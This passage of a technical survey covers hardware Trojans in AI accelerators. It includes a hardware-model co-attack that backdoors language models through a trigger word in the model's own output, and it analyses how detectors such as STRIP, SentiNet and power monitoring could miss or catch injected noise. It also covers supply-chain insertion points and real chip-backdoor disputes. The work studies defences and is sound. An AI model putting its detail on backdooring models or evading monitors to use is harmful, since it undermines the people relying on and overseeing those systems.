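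One version of the attack evades checks on the prompt, much as noise injection evades checks on the image. The trigger is a word in the model's own output, not in the prompt, so a prompt filter can't find it. For example, a user might ask for an AI assistant recommendation, and the attack starts when the model mentions OpenAI. The attack worked 99.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% on Llama-2-7B, but only 76% in a separate test with prompts about OpenAI and similar companies. Users might also notice more refusals, since Qwen2.5-3B refused 17.4% of ordinary requests with the Trojan active, compared with 10.4% without it.

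These success rates come from software models with the Trojan's effect added. For the hardware test, the researchers put the circuit into an open-source accelerator for a language model with 260,000 parameters, while the smallest model in the success tests, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion. They synthesised the design and simulated its logic, which confirmed that the circuit overwrites the right values at the right time. They acknowledge that this does not show a successful attack on the model's text. No experiment has yet combined the circuit with a language model that people would use.

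The reported increase of four lookup tables also looks too small. Comparing two 32-bit numbers depends on 64 bits, and a lookup table on this kind of chip reads at most six, so even one comparison should take roughly a dozen tables. The design software may have saved some tables elsewhere, and the paper notes that results vary slightly between runs. The Trojan is probably still tiny compared with the 233,000 tables in the whole design, but its size can't be reliably measured from the net difference between two designs.

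### How noise injection compares

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Control over the wrong answer | Added circuitry | What a defender could notice | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the image (Sadi and colleagues) | Only the task | Little, unless the attacker also knows the model | No Trojan circuit built; the pattern needs 74 to 92 KB | Extra work in the first layer | Software, plus a simulated system |
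| Replaced image (Odetola and colleagues) | Architecture, weights and sample images | Chosen picture, but not which image it replaces | 0.9% to 2.1% more lookup tables | Wrong results on up to 2% of images | Accelerator designs, without a reported run on a device |
| Swapped weights (Warnecke and colleagues) | The full model, after the chip is in use | One chosen label | 0.24% | The pattern in the image; slightly wrong scores | Physical board |
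| Gradual decline (Grimsholm and colleagues) | The weights | None | Up to 0.30% more lookup tables | Falling accuracy on repeated tests | Physical board |
| Changed hidden values (Clements and Lao) | Architecture and weights | Chosen label for one selected image | Changes to 0.03% of the neurons in one layer | A wrong label for the selected image | Simulation |
| Changed logits (Amgain and colleagues) | The full model, which the attacker must also edit | One chosen label | 71 to 100 square micrometres | The square in the image; edited weights | Circuit synthesised, attack simulated |
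| Changed language-model values (*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*) | The full model, which the attacker must also edit | A chosen kind of reply | Reported as four lookup tables and six flip-flops | Edited weights; sometimes a trigger in the prompt | Circuit synthesised and simulated on a tiny model, attack simulated on larger ones |

The percentages for added circuitry are not directly comparable, because each refers to a different accelerator, and some count lookup tables while others measure area. The amount of stored data is a fairer comparison, and it falls as the attacker knows more about the model. The smallest noise pattern in the table takes up more than 150 times as much space as the data for the Trojan that swaps weights. That Trojan replaces whole 16-byte blocks, so changing 30 weights takes at most 480 bytes. HAMLOCK's circuit needs to store little more than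 a threshold and a constant, because most of the attack is built into the model.

Noise injection is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who has the model and can change weights or logits, but it suits one who gets malicious logic into an accelerator without knowing what the customer will run on it. That attacker could instead store a replacement picture, but the model would then give the same answer every time, which is easier to notice than errors that vary with the scene.

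Input checks have a better chance against some of these attacks than others. The weight-swapping Trojan and HAMLOCK need a pattern in front of the camera, so the pattern is in the image that a detector reads. It may still be hard to find, because the detector isn't given the pattern in advance and HAMLOCK's square covers only 9 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture. Noise injection needs no such pattern, although an attacker could trigger it with something in the scene.

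## Can detectors that query the model or monitor the chip catch the attack?

Unlike input detectors, some detectors run the deployed model on altered copies of the image, read values from inside the network, or measure the chip while it runs. Injected noise can affect the outputs, internal values and measurements these detectors use, so they might catch it. But their published tests did not use noise added by hardware, so much of the evidence for or against them is indirect.

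### STRIP: blending the image with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for backdoored models. A backdoor's trigger pattern forces one label almost regardless of what else is in the picture. STRIP makes N copies of each incoming picture, blends each copy with a different randomly chosen clean picture, and runs the blends through the deployed model, which returns a probability for each class. If a handwritten 8 is blended with a 3, the model normally gives no class a high probability. If the 8 carries the trigger, the model still gives the attacker's label a high probability.

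STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over the copies:

H = (1/N) Σₙ [−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ]

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for copy n. With four classes, a copy that gets 0.25 for each has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gets 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has 0.24 bits. The detector raises an alarm when H is low.

The defender can set the threshold without examples of the attack. They compute H for many clean pictures, fit a normal distribution, and choose the value that H would fall below for only 1% of clean pictures. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, the average was 0.53, the standard deviation was 0.19, and the threshold was 0.081.

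Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of trigger and data set, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each combination and 100 copies of each picture. At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP caught every triggered picture in four of the five combinations. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. Ten copies were enough for the traffic signs, and running them added 6.1 milliseconds to the network's usual 4.6.

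STRIP does worse when a trigger works only on certain classes, because blending in images from other classes can stop the trigger from working. STRIP also failed in a small test reported in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), where it flagged none of 20 triggered images. Their entropies looked much like those of the same images without the trigger.

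### SentiNet: pasting part of the image onto others

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) deals with attacks confined to one part of a picture, such as a printed sticker. It first cuts the picture into segments and runs the model on each to find other classes the picture might contain. It keeps the two most confident answers besides the picture's own label.

SentiNet then uses Grad-CAM, which computes gradients in the last layers to produce a rough heatmap of the areas that contributed most to a label. It makes one heatmap for the picture's label and one for each of the other two classes. Subtracting the overlap helps isolate a region that mattered only for the suspicious label.

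SentiNet then pastes this region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many now get the suspicious label. A large, ordinary object could also change many labels by covering what was there before, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape and records how confident the model remains. A malicious sticker changes many labels, but random noise in its place leaves the model confident. The defender fits a curve to the results for clean pictures, and SentiNet flags anything too far outside it.

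Chou and colleagues' detector caught 98.5% of successful sticker attacks on ImageNet photographs, with 4.8% false alarms. On video of a real printed sticker, it caught 93.7% of the frames, with 9.8% false alarms. On a backdoored road-sign detector, it caught 85% of attacks, with 13.1% false alarms. The researchers estimate that it would take about 2.5 seconds per picture, mostly for segmentation. That is far too slow for a car that must respond to each frame.

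### What if the queries pass through the compromised chip?

Sadi and colleagues argue that their attack evades both detectors, but they tested neither. Their main reason is that both detectors were designed for patches, whereas universal noise covers the whole image. They also object that running such detectors takes extra accelerator hardware, energy and time.

The argument about patches is convincing for SentiNet. Chou and colleagues exclude noise that covers the whole picture from their threat model, and they show that it can produce a heatmap the attacker chooses. The argument is much weaker for STRIP. Gao and colleagues tested a see-through Hello Kitty image that covered the entire picture, and STRIP separated clean and triggered pictures without error. The margin was thin, since the lowest entropy for a clean picture was 0.0035 and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024. The model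 had also been trained to respond to that trigger, which is not the case with universal noise.

The argument also overlooks where the copies run. STRIP sends them to the deployed model, so they pass through the compromised chip. If the noise stays on, the chip computes

f(αx + βtₙ + v)

for each copy, where tₙ is the clean picture blended in and α and β are the blending weights. Had the noise already been in x, blending would have weakened it to αv. Noise that the chip adds reaches every copy at full strength, which should make it easier for STRIP to detect than the same noise in the picture.

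The direction in which the entropy would move is less clear. Universal noise tends to push images towards a few dominant labels. If the network gives those labels confidently, the entropy H falls and STRIP raises an alarm. This is plausible because Sun and colleagues found that the noise's features outweigh the image's in deep layers.

But STRIP's formula measures how confident the model is about each copy, not whether the copies share a label. If the noise pushed most copies towards the same label with low confidence, H could stay normal or even rise, and STRIP has no upper threshold. A defender could add one and count how often each label appears, with almost no extra work.

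The result also depends on when the trigger turns on the noise. Suppose it does so for one run of the network in 1,000. If the noise hits the run that produces the label, the copies are normally clean and STRIP finds nothing. If it hits one of ten copies instead, the average entropy H barely changes. On the traffic-sign network, a single copy whose entropy dropped from 0.53 to zero would lower H to about 0.48, well above the threshold of 0.081.

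STRIP has a reasonable chance of catching the attack only if the noise stays on for a while. In that case, running a stored picture with known scores between camera frames would also test for the noise, with one extra run instead of ten.

SentiNet might also react to noise that stays on, though not for the reason its designers intended. Many of its 100 test pictures could get the same dominant label whatever it pasted onto them, even a patch of random noise. A defender would learn that something was wrong, but the region SentiNet flagged would be meaningless.

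### Tests on a simulated Trojan chip

The closest published test involves HAMLOCK, the attack in which an edited model recognises a small square and a circuit in the chip then raises one logit. Amgain and colleagues tried two detectors that need only the model's inputs and outputs, STRIP and the more recent BBCal. They ran both on the edited model alone, as a model repository would receive it, and on the same model with the hardware Trojan's effect included, as a user of the finished device would encounter it.

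They also tried IBD-PSC and TED, two detectors that need access to the model's internals, but only on the model without the Trojan. For comparison, they ran all four detectors on DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that edits a model's weights. The table gives the range of AUC across their data sets and networks.

| Attack | STRIP | BBCal | IBD-PSC | TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK, with the Trojan | 0.45–0.52 | 0.37–0.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
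| HAMLOCK, edited model alone | 0.47–0.60 | 0.49–0.58 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.47–0.51 |
| DFBA, no Trojan | 0.48–0.63 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.99 |

STRIP and BBCal did little better than guessing. When BBCal flagged many triggered pictures, it flagged just as many clean ones. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it flagged 69% of pictures with the square and 70% of those without.

The DFBA row shows that the same two detectors also missed a backdoor that needs no malicious chip, which suggests that the hardware was not the main reason for this failure. Help Net Security's article on the attack, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, reports that these tools catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time. That is true of IBD-PSC and TED but not of STRIP or BBCal.

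Amgain and colleagues do not explain in detail why STRIP performed so poorly. A likely reason is that blending fades the square, so the edited neuron no longer responds strongly enough to set off the circuit. If the circuit had fired on the blended copies, the raised logit would have produced the same confident answer every time, which is the pattern STRIP flags.

Noise injection differs on both counts. The noise enters after the blending, so blending can't fade it, and its trigger need not be in the picture. The HAMLOCK results are therefore weak evidence about injected noise, but they do show that STRIP's high scores in its original tests don't carry over to every attack.

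IBD-PSC and TED gave near-random results because, without the Trojan, the edited model labels pictures with the square correctly, so there is hardly any misbehaviour to detect. These results don't show how well either detector would work if it could read the values inside a compromised chip.

### Reading the values between layers

Noise added to the first layer's input changes the output of that layer and every later layer. A Trojan that only raises a logit does not change the output of any earlier layer. A monitor that reads the middle layers may therefore catch injected noise, but it cannot catch a change made only to the logits.

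A range check on the logits might help detect HAMLOCK. Amgain and colleagues set the boost at 1.1 times the largest logit they saw on a small set of clean images, so the winning logit may be unusually high. The host could compare it with the normal range if the chip returns logits and not only a label.

For noise, the monitor needs to know what normal values look like. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, measured how far adversarial images move a network's last layer. They altered pictures of the digit 0 so that a small network read them as 6, then recorded the ten outputs of the last layer, h(x). As an anomaly score they used the distance from the average output for clean zeros, μ:

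D(x) = ‖h(x) − μ‖

The altered pictures scored clearly higher than clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any picture that the network reads as a 6 has a high score for 6 and a low one for 0. In use, a monitor doesn't know the true digit, so it has to distinguish an altered 0 from a real 6. The entropy that Sun and colleagues measured in deep layers is a more useful signal because it differs between clean and noisy images and can be measured without knowing the correct label.

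The monitor must also get the values by a path that the attacker doesn't control. If each layer's output goes to shared memory, the host can read it there, but the suspect chip wrote it and could have falsified it. Reading it there still helps against a malicious block that only fetches data, because the blocks that compute and write the results are genuine and their output reflects the noise.

An attacker who controls the whole accelerator could write false values. To make them match the current frame, the chip would have to process both the clean picture and the noisy one, which roughly doubles its work. It could instead repeat values saved from an earlier frame, but these might not fit the label it gives the current frame.

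Another option is a monitoring block inside the chip that reads data as it moves between other blocks. This would work even when the intermediate results never reach memory. If the monitor comes from a different supplier, one malicious supplier can't control both it and the accelerator, but the foundry that makes the chip still handles both.

The amount of data limits what a monitor can read in practice. The first layer of VGG-16 produces 224 · 224 · 64 = 3.2 million values per image, so a monitor would probably read only a late layer, which produces far fewer. Amgain and colleagues left TED out of their ImageNet tests because it was extremely slow and took too much storage.

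They also excluded tests that inspect the model inside a finished chip, which they considered practically impossible for a customer. Yet Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's authors, told Help Net Security that a runtime check on the model's internal behaviour "can be very effective" against backdoors and other security problems. The two positions are compatible if the chip's designer builds in the monitor from the start. Bhunia's view of runtime checks deserves some weight because he helped design the attack, but the paper neither includes nor tests such a monitor. He also called for checks of the manufactured silicon for malicious circuits, however small.

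### Measuring the chip from outside

A physical monitor doesn't have to rely on data the chip reports. Paul and Zuzak's detector, AdvScan, uses the chip's power consumption. The defender puts a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it, which rises and falls with the current the chip draws. The recording, called a trace, covers only the network's last layer, because Paul and Zuzak compared all the layers and found that adversarial inputs stood out least in the early ones and most in the last. A filter then keeps a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's regular activity shows up, and removes most of the electrical noise.

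Before the device goes into use, the defender records about 100 traces of clean inputs for each class. One trace, picked at random, becomes the template for its class. AdvScan computes how strongly each of the other traces correlates with it, which gives an average correlation r̄ and a standard deviation s. When a new input arrives, AdvScan correlates its trace with the template for whatever label the model has just given. With a single new trace, the test comes down to

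t = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is the new correlation. AdvScan raises an alarm if a clean input would give a value this extreme less than once in 100,000 times. That means r has to lie more than four standard deviations from the average.

If noise makes the network read a 0 as a 6, AdvScan can tell the altered 0 from a real 6 by comparing the input's trace with those of genuine sixes.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two Arm-based microcontrollers (Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M33), small processors of the kind found in household devices. The models classified handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands. Among 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial ones and raised no false alarms. Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detection threshold and weakens the noise until the alarm stops. In 500 runs for each kind of attack, noise weak enough to get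 past AdvScan never fooled the model. This was a fairly mild test, because the attacker only weakened the noise and did not optimise it to produce a normal power trace.

AdvScan raised no false alarms in the tests, but its threshold allows one per 100,000 clean inputs even if everything works as intended. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so AdvScan would raise about one false alarm every hour. If an attacker altered one frame in a million, there would be ten false alarms for each true one. These estimates depend on clean correlations following a normal distribution. Paul and Zuzak checked this with 100 values per class, too few to tell us much about events as rare as one in 100,000.

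AdvHunter, a detector that Alam and Maniatakos published in 2024, uses performance counters, which are registers inside a processor that count events such as memory accesses. Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%, without a separate false-alarm rate, and note that it needs no adversarial examples for training. They also list EMShepherd, which measures electromagnetic emissions, with an accuracy above 90% and a delay of 169 milliseconds. EMShepherd is closer to the case of an attack inside an AI accelerator because its tests used accelerators on reconfigurable chips.

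### Would physical monitoring work on injected noise?

Paul and Zuzak assume an attacker who can alter only the input, and they computed the noise separately for each input. They did not test universal noise or noise added by hardware. Their comparison of AdvHunter and EMShepherd also concerns adversarial inputs.

Some of AdvScan's success should carry over to noise added inside the chip, because the chip computes f(x + v) whether the noise arrived in the picture or the chip added it. The last layer therefore receives the same data either way. Universal noise that changes the label should affect the last layer too, although nobody has measured whether the effect is as clear as it is for noise made for one image.

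A compromised chip rules out the fastest way of running AdvScan, in which the chip measures its own power and performs the test itself. That takes 2.6 milliseconds, including about 1 millisecond for the network. Using a separate converter and a second microcontroller makes the measurement independent of the suspect chip. Paul and Zuzak estimate that this takes 12.6 milliseconds over a fast link and 871 over the slowest one. AdvScan can hold back the model's answer until the test is done, or let the answer through and raise the alarm later. In the second case, a car at 100 kilometres per hour would travel 24 metres before an alarm arrived over the slowest link.

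The bigger doubt is whether power monitoring would work at the scale of an accelerator. A microcontroller carries out only a few operations at a time, so its power use follows the data closely. An accelerator may run tens of thousands of multiply-accumulates at once, and their power use merges into one signal. Small differences in the data could be much harder to find in that signal, and we can't tell how much harder from results on two microcontrollers.

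Performance counters on the host's processor could register the extra copying when tampered code interleaves the rows, as in the simulation by Sadi and colleagues. But they would hardly register noise that malicious logic adds inside a separate accelerator. Counters inside the accelerator could register it, but they are part of the design that the attacker may have altered.

### Baselines and drift

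AdvScan compares the device with its own past behaviour, so the defender doesn't need a second chip known to be clean. Testers who use power measurements to look for dormant Trojans often need one. A Trojan spoils AdvScan's baseline only if it is injecting noise during the recording. If its trigger is off, the last layer processes the same data as on a clean chip.

Recording it takes about 1,000 traces for ten classes and would take about 100,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, all from pictures that the model labels correctly. The defender has to repeat the recording for each device and after any substantial change to the model.

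Temperature and ageing also change how much power a chip draws. Paul and Zuzak recommend recording a new baseline from time to time so that this slow drift doesn't cause false alarms. But the new baseline could also include the effects of a Trojan that gradually makes a model worse, like those of Grimsholm and colleagues. Keeping the first baseline for comparison would help guard against this.

An alarm doesn't identify its cause either, because the same deviation could come from an adversarial picture, a hardware fault, a model update or an old chip. To find out whether the chip added the noise, an investigator could save the picture and run it on a trusted machine. If the label there is normal, the picture was probably clean and the device at fault.

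### When the monitor fails

A monitor can itself fail. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in hardware malware detectors, which are small classifiers that use performance counters to spot malicious programs. These detectors are designed to detect malware, not adversarial noise, but AdvHunter relies on the same kind of signal.

They simulated 453,174 faults in 140 versions of such detectors. Each fault either fixed a decision inside the detector at one value or flipped one bit of a stored number. They called a fault critical if it lowered the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points. In the 128 versions whose simulations finished, 5.7% of the faults in decision trees were critical, compared with 14.3% in detectors built on weighted sums. One decision tree normally caught 97.0% of malware, and its worst single fault reduced this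 to 36.9%. In one detector based on weighted sums, a single flipped bit reduced the share caught to zero.

Zeraatkar and colleagues classed about 70% of the faults in decision trees as silent, meaning that detection and false-alarm rates both changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. These faults do almost no damage on average, though they may change the result for a few programs. The critical faults are more worrying because their effect can also be hard to notice. An operator rarely knows how many attacks a monitor has missed, and a monitor that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to report.

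The remedy is to test the monitor with known attacks. Ten would usually reveal the worst fault in the decision tree, since a fault-free detector should catch nine or ten and the faulty one about four. The same approach could work for AdvScan. A defender could feed the device a few adversarial images at random times and check that each one triggers the alarm.

Redundancy also helped in the simulations. Having ten detectors vote equally reduced the share of critical faults in 26 of 27 comparisons, but took about ten times the circuit area. Protecting only the most important parts took less area. For the decision tree, protecting 16 of its 115 units was predicted to cut the worst loss from 60.1 percentage points to 3.3 while adding 35% to the detector's area. These estimates come from simplified models, which assume that the protection corrects every fault it covers. They also concern isolated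 faults, whereas an attacker who designed the monitor could disable all ten detectors at once.

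## Who could insert the malicious logic, and what would stop them?

Every detector relies on some part of the machine that the attacker doesn't control, and which part that is depends on where the attacker got in. Some companies design, manufacture and assemble a chip, while others write its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and send it updates. Warnecke and colleagues point out that one dishonest party among them is often enough to insert malicious logic.

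Securing a single stage therefore reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose each of seven stages independently has a 1% chance of hiding an attacker. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. Eliminating the risk at one stage lowers that to 5.9%.

### Circuit-block suppliers

Chip designers license many blocks, and sometimes the whole accelerator, from outside companies. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, lists manufacturing and the integration of outside blocks as two points where Trojans can enter.

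A supplier can change anything inside its own block but sees little of the rest of the chip. That may be enough to inject noise if the block fetches images from memory, since universal noise can be made without the customer's model. The supplier also decides how much memory the block contains, so the stored noise pattern could look like part of a buffer. Choosing the right noise strength is harder because the customer's software may rescale the pixels in ways the supplier can't predict.

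Suppliers often encrypt their blocks to protect their designs, so the customer may be unable to read the source code. If the supplier wrote the only version, the customer also has no clean one to compare it with. Warnecke and colleagues note that mathematical proofs that a block matches its specification don't help much if the supplier carries them out.

### The design team

An engineer on the design team sees the complete source code, the image format and the tests the chip will have to pass, which makes noise injection feasible. The main obstacle is that other people may notice. Colleagues review the code, version control records who changed each line, and someone may ask why the chip has a memory that the specification doesn't mention.

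These obstacles disappear if the company itself is malicious. Amgain and colleagues consider a customer who gives a finished model to a dishonest hardware maker, which edits the model and builds a chip to match. They limit this scenario to specialised chips for small devices and exclude general-purpose processors such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models. A maker with the customer's model would have little reason to inject noise instead of changing the weights or the logits.

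### Design and compiler tools

Software turns the design's source code into gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. A tampered version of this software can change the design after the engineers have reviewed it, leaving the source code clean. But it has to locate the right place for the change in a design that the attacker may never have seen. This is easier for a tool that builds only neural-network accelerators, such as FINN, the compiler through which Ahmed and colleagues inserted their Trojan. Amgain and colleagues describe how a malicious toolchain for a reconfigurable chip can corrupt the assignment of weights to on-chip memory.

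A different kind of compiler translates a trained model into instructions for an existing accelerator. It handles the first layer's filters and stride, and often the scale of the input, which is most of the information that noise injection requires. The noise pattern could be stored with the weights as ordinary data. An inspection of the chip would then find nothing, because the chip would be genuine.

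The model's owner is more likely to find this change than one made in silicon. The owner can count the operations in the compiled program, where noise interleaving would show up as a doubled first layer. Compiling the model with a second, independently written tool and comparing the outputs would also help, provided the two tools don't share the tampered component.

### The foundry

A foundry receives the layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. It normally doesn't get the source code or the names engineers gave the signals. Its staff can alter the masks, the templates for printing each layer, but first they have to work out what the circuit does.

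To inject noise into a finished layout, an attacker would have to find the path that pixels take, learn the number format and find room for the noise pattern. Storing a 74 KB pattern in read-only memory with one transistor per bit would take about 600,000 transistors. That is a tiny share of the billions in many accelerators, but a finished layout may have little free space in the right place. The regular structure of an accelerator makes the pixel path easier to find. Tesla's first chip, for example, feeds 256 bytes into its multiply-accumulate units on every clock cycle. This requires 2,048 parallel wires, and a bundle that wide is easy to spot.

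A foundry acting alone could therefore inject noise, but doing so would be awkward. Amgain and colleagues' tiny circuit for raising one logit would suit a foundry much better, although it also requires an edited model.

In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, one party can build the Trojan and another can prepare the malicious data later, without detailed knowledge of each other's work, so the foundry doesn't have to carry out the whole attack. They consider this within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations, but it would be very difficult for anyone else.

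### Packaging and integration

Companies that package chips and build them into products receive finished silicon. They can't easily change its circuits, but they can replace the chip or add a component beside it.

The connection between external memory and the accelerator is the natural place for an extra component. According to Lee and colleagues, an attacker who can probe this connection can read and change both the data and the memory addresses. A component there could add noise after the host had checked the frame, but it would have to pick out the image from other traffic and alter it at full memory speed, which is much harder than altering frames on a camera cable.

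Encrypting and authenticating the data in memory would stop this. Many large accelerators also have memory inside the same package as the processor, so the connection between them isn't exposed for a later attacker to tap. The company that assembles the package still has access to that connection.

To swap the chip, an attacker needs access to the distribution chain. Osborne (2026) says in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are already getting into global distribution. Counterfeiters usually want money and sell old or inferior parts under a better label, but a buyer who can't recognise a relabelled chip probably can't recognise a malicious one either.

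### Firmware and drivers

An accelerator's driver, the host software that controls it, tells the accelerator where to find each frame. A tampered driver can therefore change the frame after the input check. A tampered library of ready-made routines, such as convolution, can do the same. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated noise injection by altering a compiled convolution routine. More generally, Lee and colleagues note that an attacker with root access to the host can reach the data meant for an accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself.

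Most attackers have little reason to alter a chip. With only a computer intrusion, they can tamper with software to produce the same wrong label, then adapt the malicious code to a new model or delete it afterwards. Altering the chip is worthwhile mainly for an attacker who expects the owner to reinstall or closely inspect the software.

Attackers do get this kind of access. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its main processor is off. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in one maker's controller firmware that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that June, apparently the first of its kind there.

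In October 2026 Eclypsium showed that someone with low-level access to an AI system could change its answers. CNN first reported the research in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations on an Nvidia platform. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

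Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed Eclypsium's findings. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Both can be right, because the protection helps only on machines where it is present and switched on. Eclypsium changed weights rather than adding noise to an input, but an intruder who can rewrite weights in an accelerator's memory can probably rewrite an image there too.

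Some attacks don't need tampered firmware. Osborne cites work at the University of Toronto in which flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An operator would quickly notice this effect, which is cruder than noise that appears only when a trigger fires.

### Field updates

An attacker who controls a product's updates can replace its drivers, its firmware and often its model. The attacker can then easily inject noise, and can send a new noise pattern whenever the owner retrains the model.

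Updates also let an attacker choose victims. Warnecke and colleagues describe a scenario in which a car maker's entire fleet carries the same dormant Trojan, but the attacker sends the malicious weights only to selected cars. An attacker could send a noise pattern the same way, and a tester who bought a car from a dealer would then examine one that had never received it.

### Has anyone found a Trojan in a real chip?

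The best-documented case is the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with military and industrial customers. Its maker, Actel, which had become part of Microsemi, advertised that nobody could read a customer's design back out of a programmed chip. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) showed that this claim was false.

The researchers began with the chip's test port, which engineers use to program the chip and look for faults. They found many of the port's commands in the maker's software. They then tried undocumented commands and measured the chip's power use through a 20-ohm resistor to see which ones did something different. The chip masked some operations so well that the signal had less than a hundredth of the power of the noise, so they switched to a more sensitive method of their own. This gave them a secret key that unlocked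 the customer's design. Since the function was in the silicon, no update could remove it from chips already in use.

Microsemi initially said it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the claims (Scientific American, *A Hacker-Ready Chip*). In a fuller reply, it said the key gave access to a factory test facility that it disables on the devices it ships (Schneier, 2012, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*).

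The dispute is largely about purpose. Skorobogatov and Woods accept that many chipmakers leave undocumented test commands in their products, but they call this one a deliberate backdoor because it bypasses the protection of the customer's design. The same evidence would also fit an overly powerful factory test function that nobody properly locked. Skorobogatov recalls in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that an early draft of the paper, made public by accident in May 2012, started rumours about Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors. In the paper, he and Woods say that outsiders can't know who added such functions or at what stage.

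Amgain and colleagues cite this chip as a documented silicon backdoor. It is good evidence that a hidden function can survive in a chip sold as highly secure, but not that anyone has sabotaged a chip during manufacture. The function also didn't change the results of any computation. Someone with the key could have reprogrammed the chip with a Trojan, but noise injection would have been hard to fit because a 74 KB pattern would take up almost a third of the chip's 1,913,600 configuration bits.

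The best-known claim about server boards has much less public evidence. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that some of the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021. An added chip should be fairly easy to prove, because anyone with the board could examine it. Nobody has publicly produced one in eight years, which counts heavily against the story.

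The most recent dispute concerns an AI accelerator, the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the chip and asked about remote tracking and shutdown. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator explained that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had reportedly described the technology as mature. The regulator gave no results from testing an H20.

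In *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*, Tang (2025) quotes Nvidia's reply that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against ever adding backdoors, because criminals could use them too. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

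This denial has some value as evidence, since a lie would seriously harm the company if anyone exposed it. But a chip company can be confident only about what it meant to build, and it may not know about a Trojan that a supplier or a foundry added. The regulator's questions also weren't about altered results, so the affair isn't directly relevant to noise injection.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan of any kind in a commercial AI accelerator, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there have been no widely observed incidents in deep-learning accelerators. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people look inside finished chips and an occasional wrong label looks like an ordinary model error. Still, firmware attacks have been publicly documented, unlike attacks through accelerator circuits, so a defender with a limited budget should start with the software.

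### Trusted foundries

The most direct protection against a dishonest foundry is to use one that the buyer, or the buyer's government, has vetted. The US Defense Department started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 with IBM's factories. It later extended accreditation to other companies, including designers, mask makers and packaging firms. Accreditors check staff, premises and procedures, so accreditation mainly protects against an insider who alters a design or an outsider who intercepts it.

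A trusted foundry will still manufacture any Trojan that is already in the design. Buyers who insist on an accredited foundry have also often had to accept older manufacturing technology. That may be tolerable for a missile's guidance chip, but it is a serious handicap for an AI accelerator, which customers buy for its speed.

### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing uses an advanced foundry but tries to hide part of the design from it. The foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory, which can use older equipment, adds the upper layers. Because the foundry never gets the complete circuit, it has more trouble finding the right place for a Trojan.

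If the split cuts ten wires, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the ends on one side with those on the other. A real chip has far more cut wires. But some matches are much more likely than others, because design software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. An attacker can get many of the connections right by matching the nearest ends first.

This protection is probably even weaker for accelerators, because they repeat the same MAC circuit thousands of times and an attacker has to work it out only once. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely, which adds cost and can reduce the number of working chips. Splitting production between them does not stop a Trojan that a block supplier or a design tool has already inserted.

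### Logic locking

Logic locking hides the circuit's function instead of its wiring. The designer adds extra gates that depend on a secret key and loads the key into the chip after manufacture. In the simplest version, a wire w becomes

w′ = w XOR k,

where k is one bit of the key. If the correct value is 0, then k = 0 leaves the wire unchanged and k = 1 inverts it. The designer can also invert the wire beforehand, so that 1 is the correct value, and the foundry can't tell from the extra gate which value is right. With 128 such bits there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

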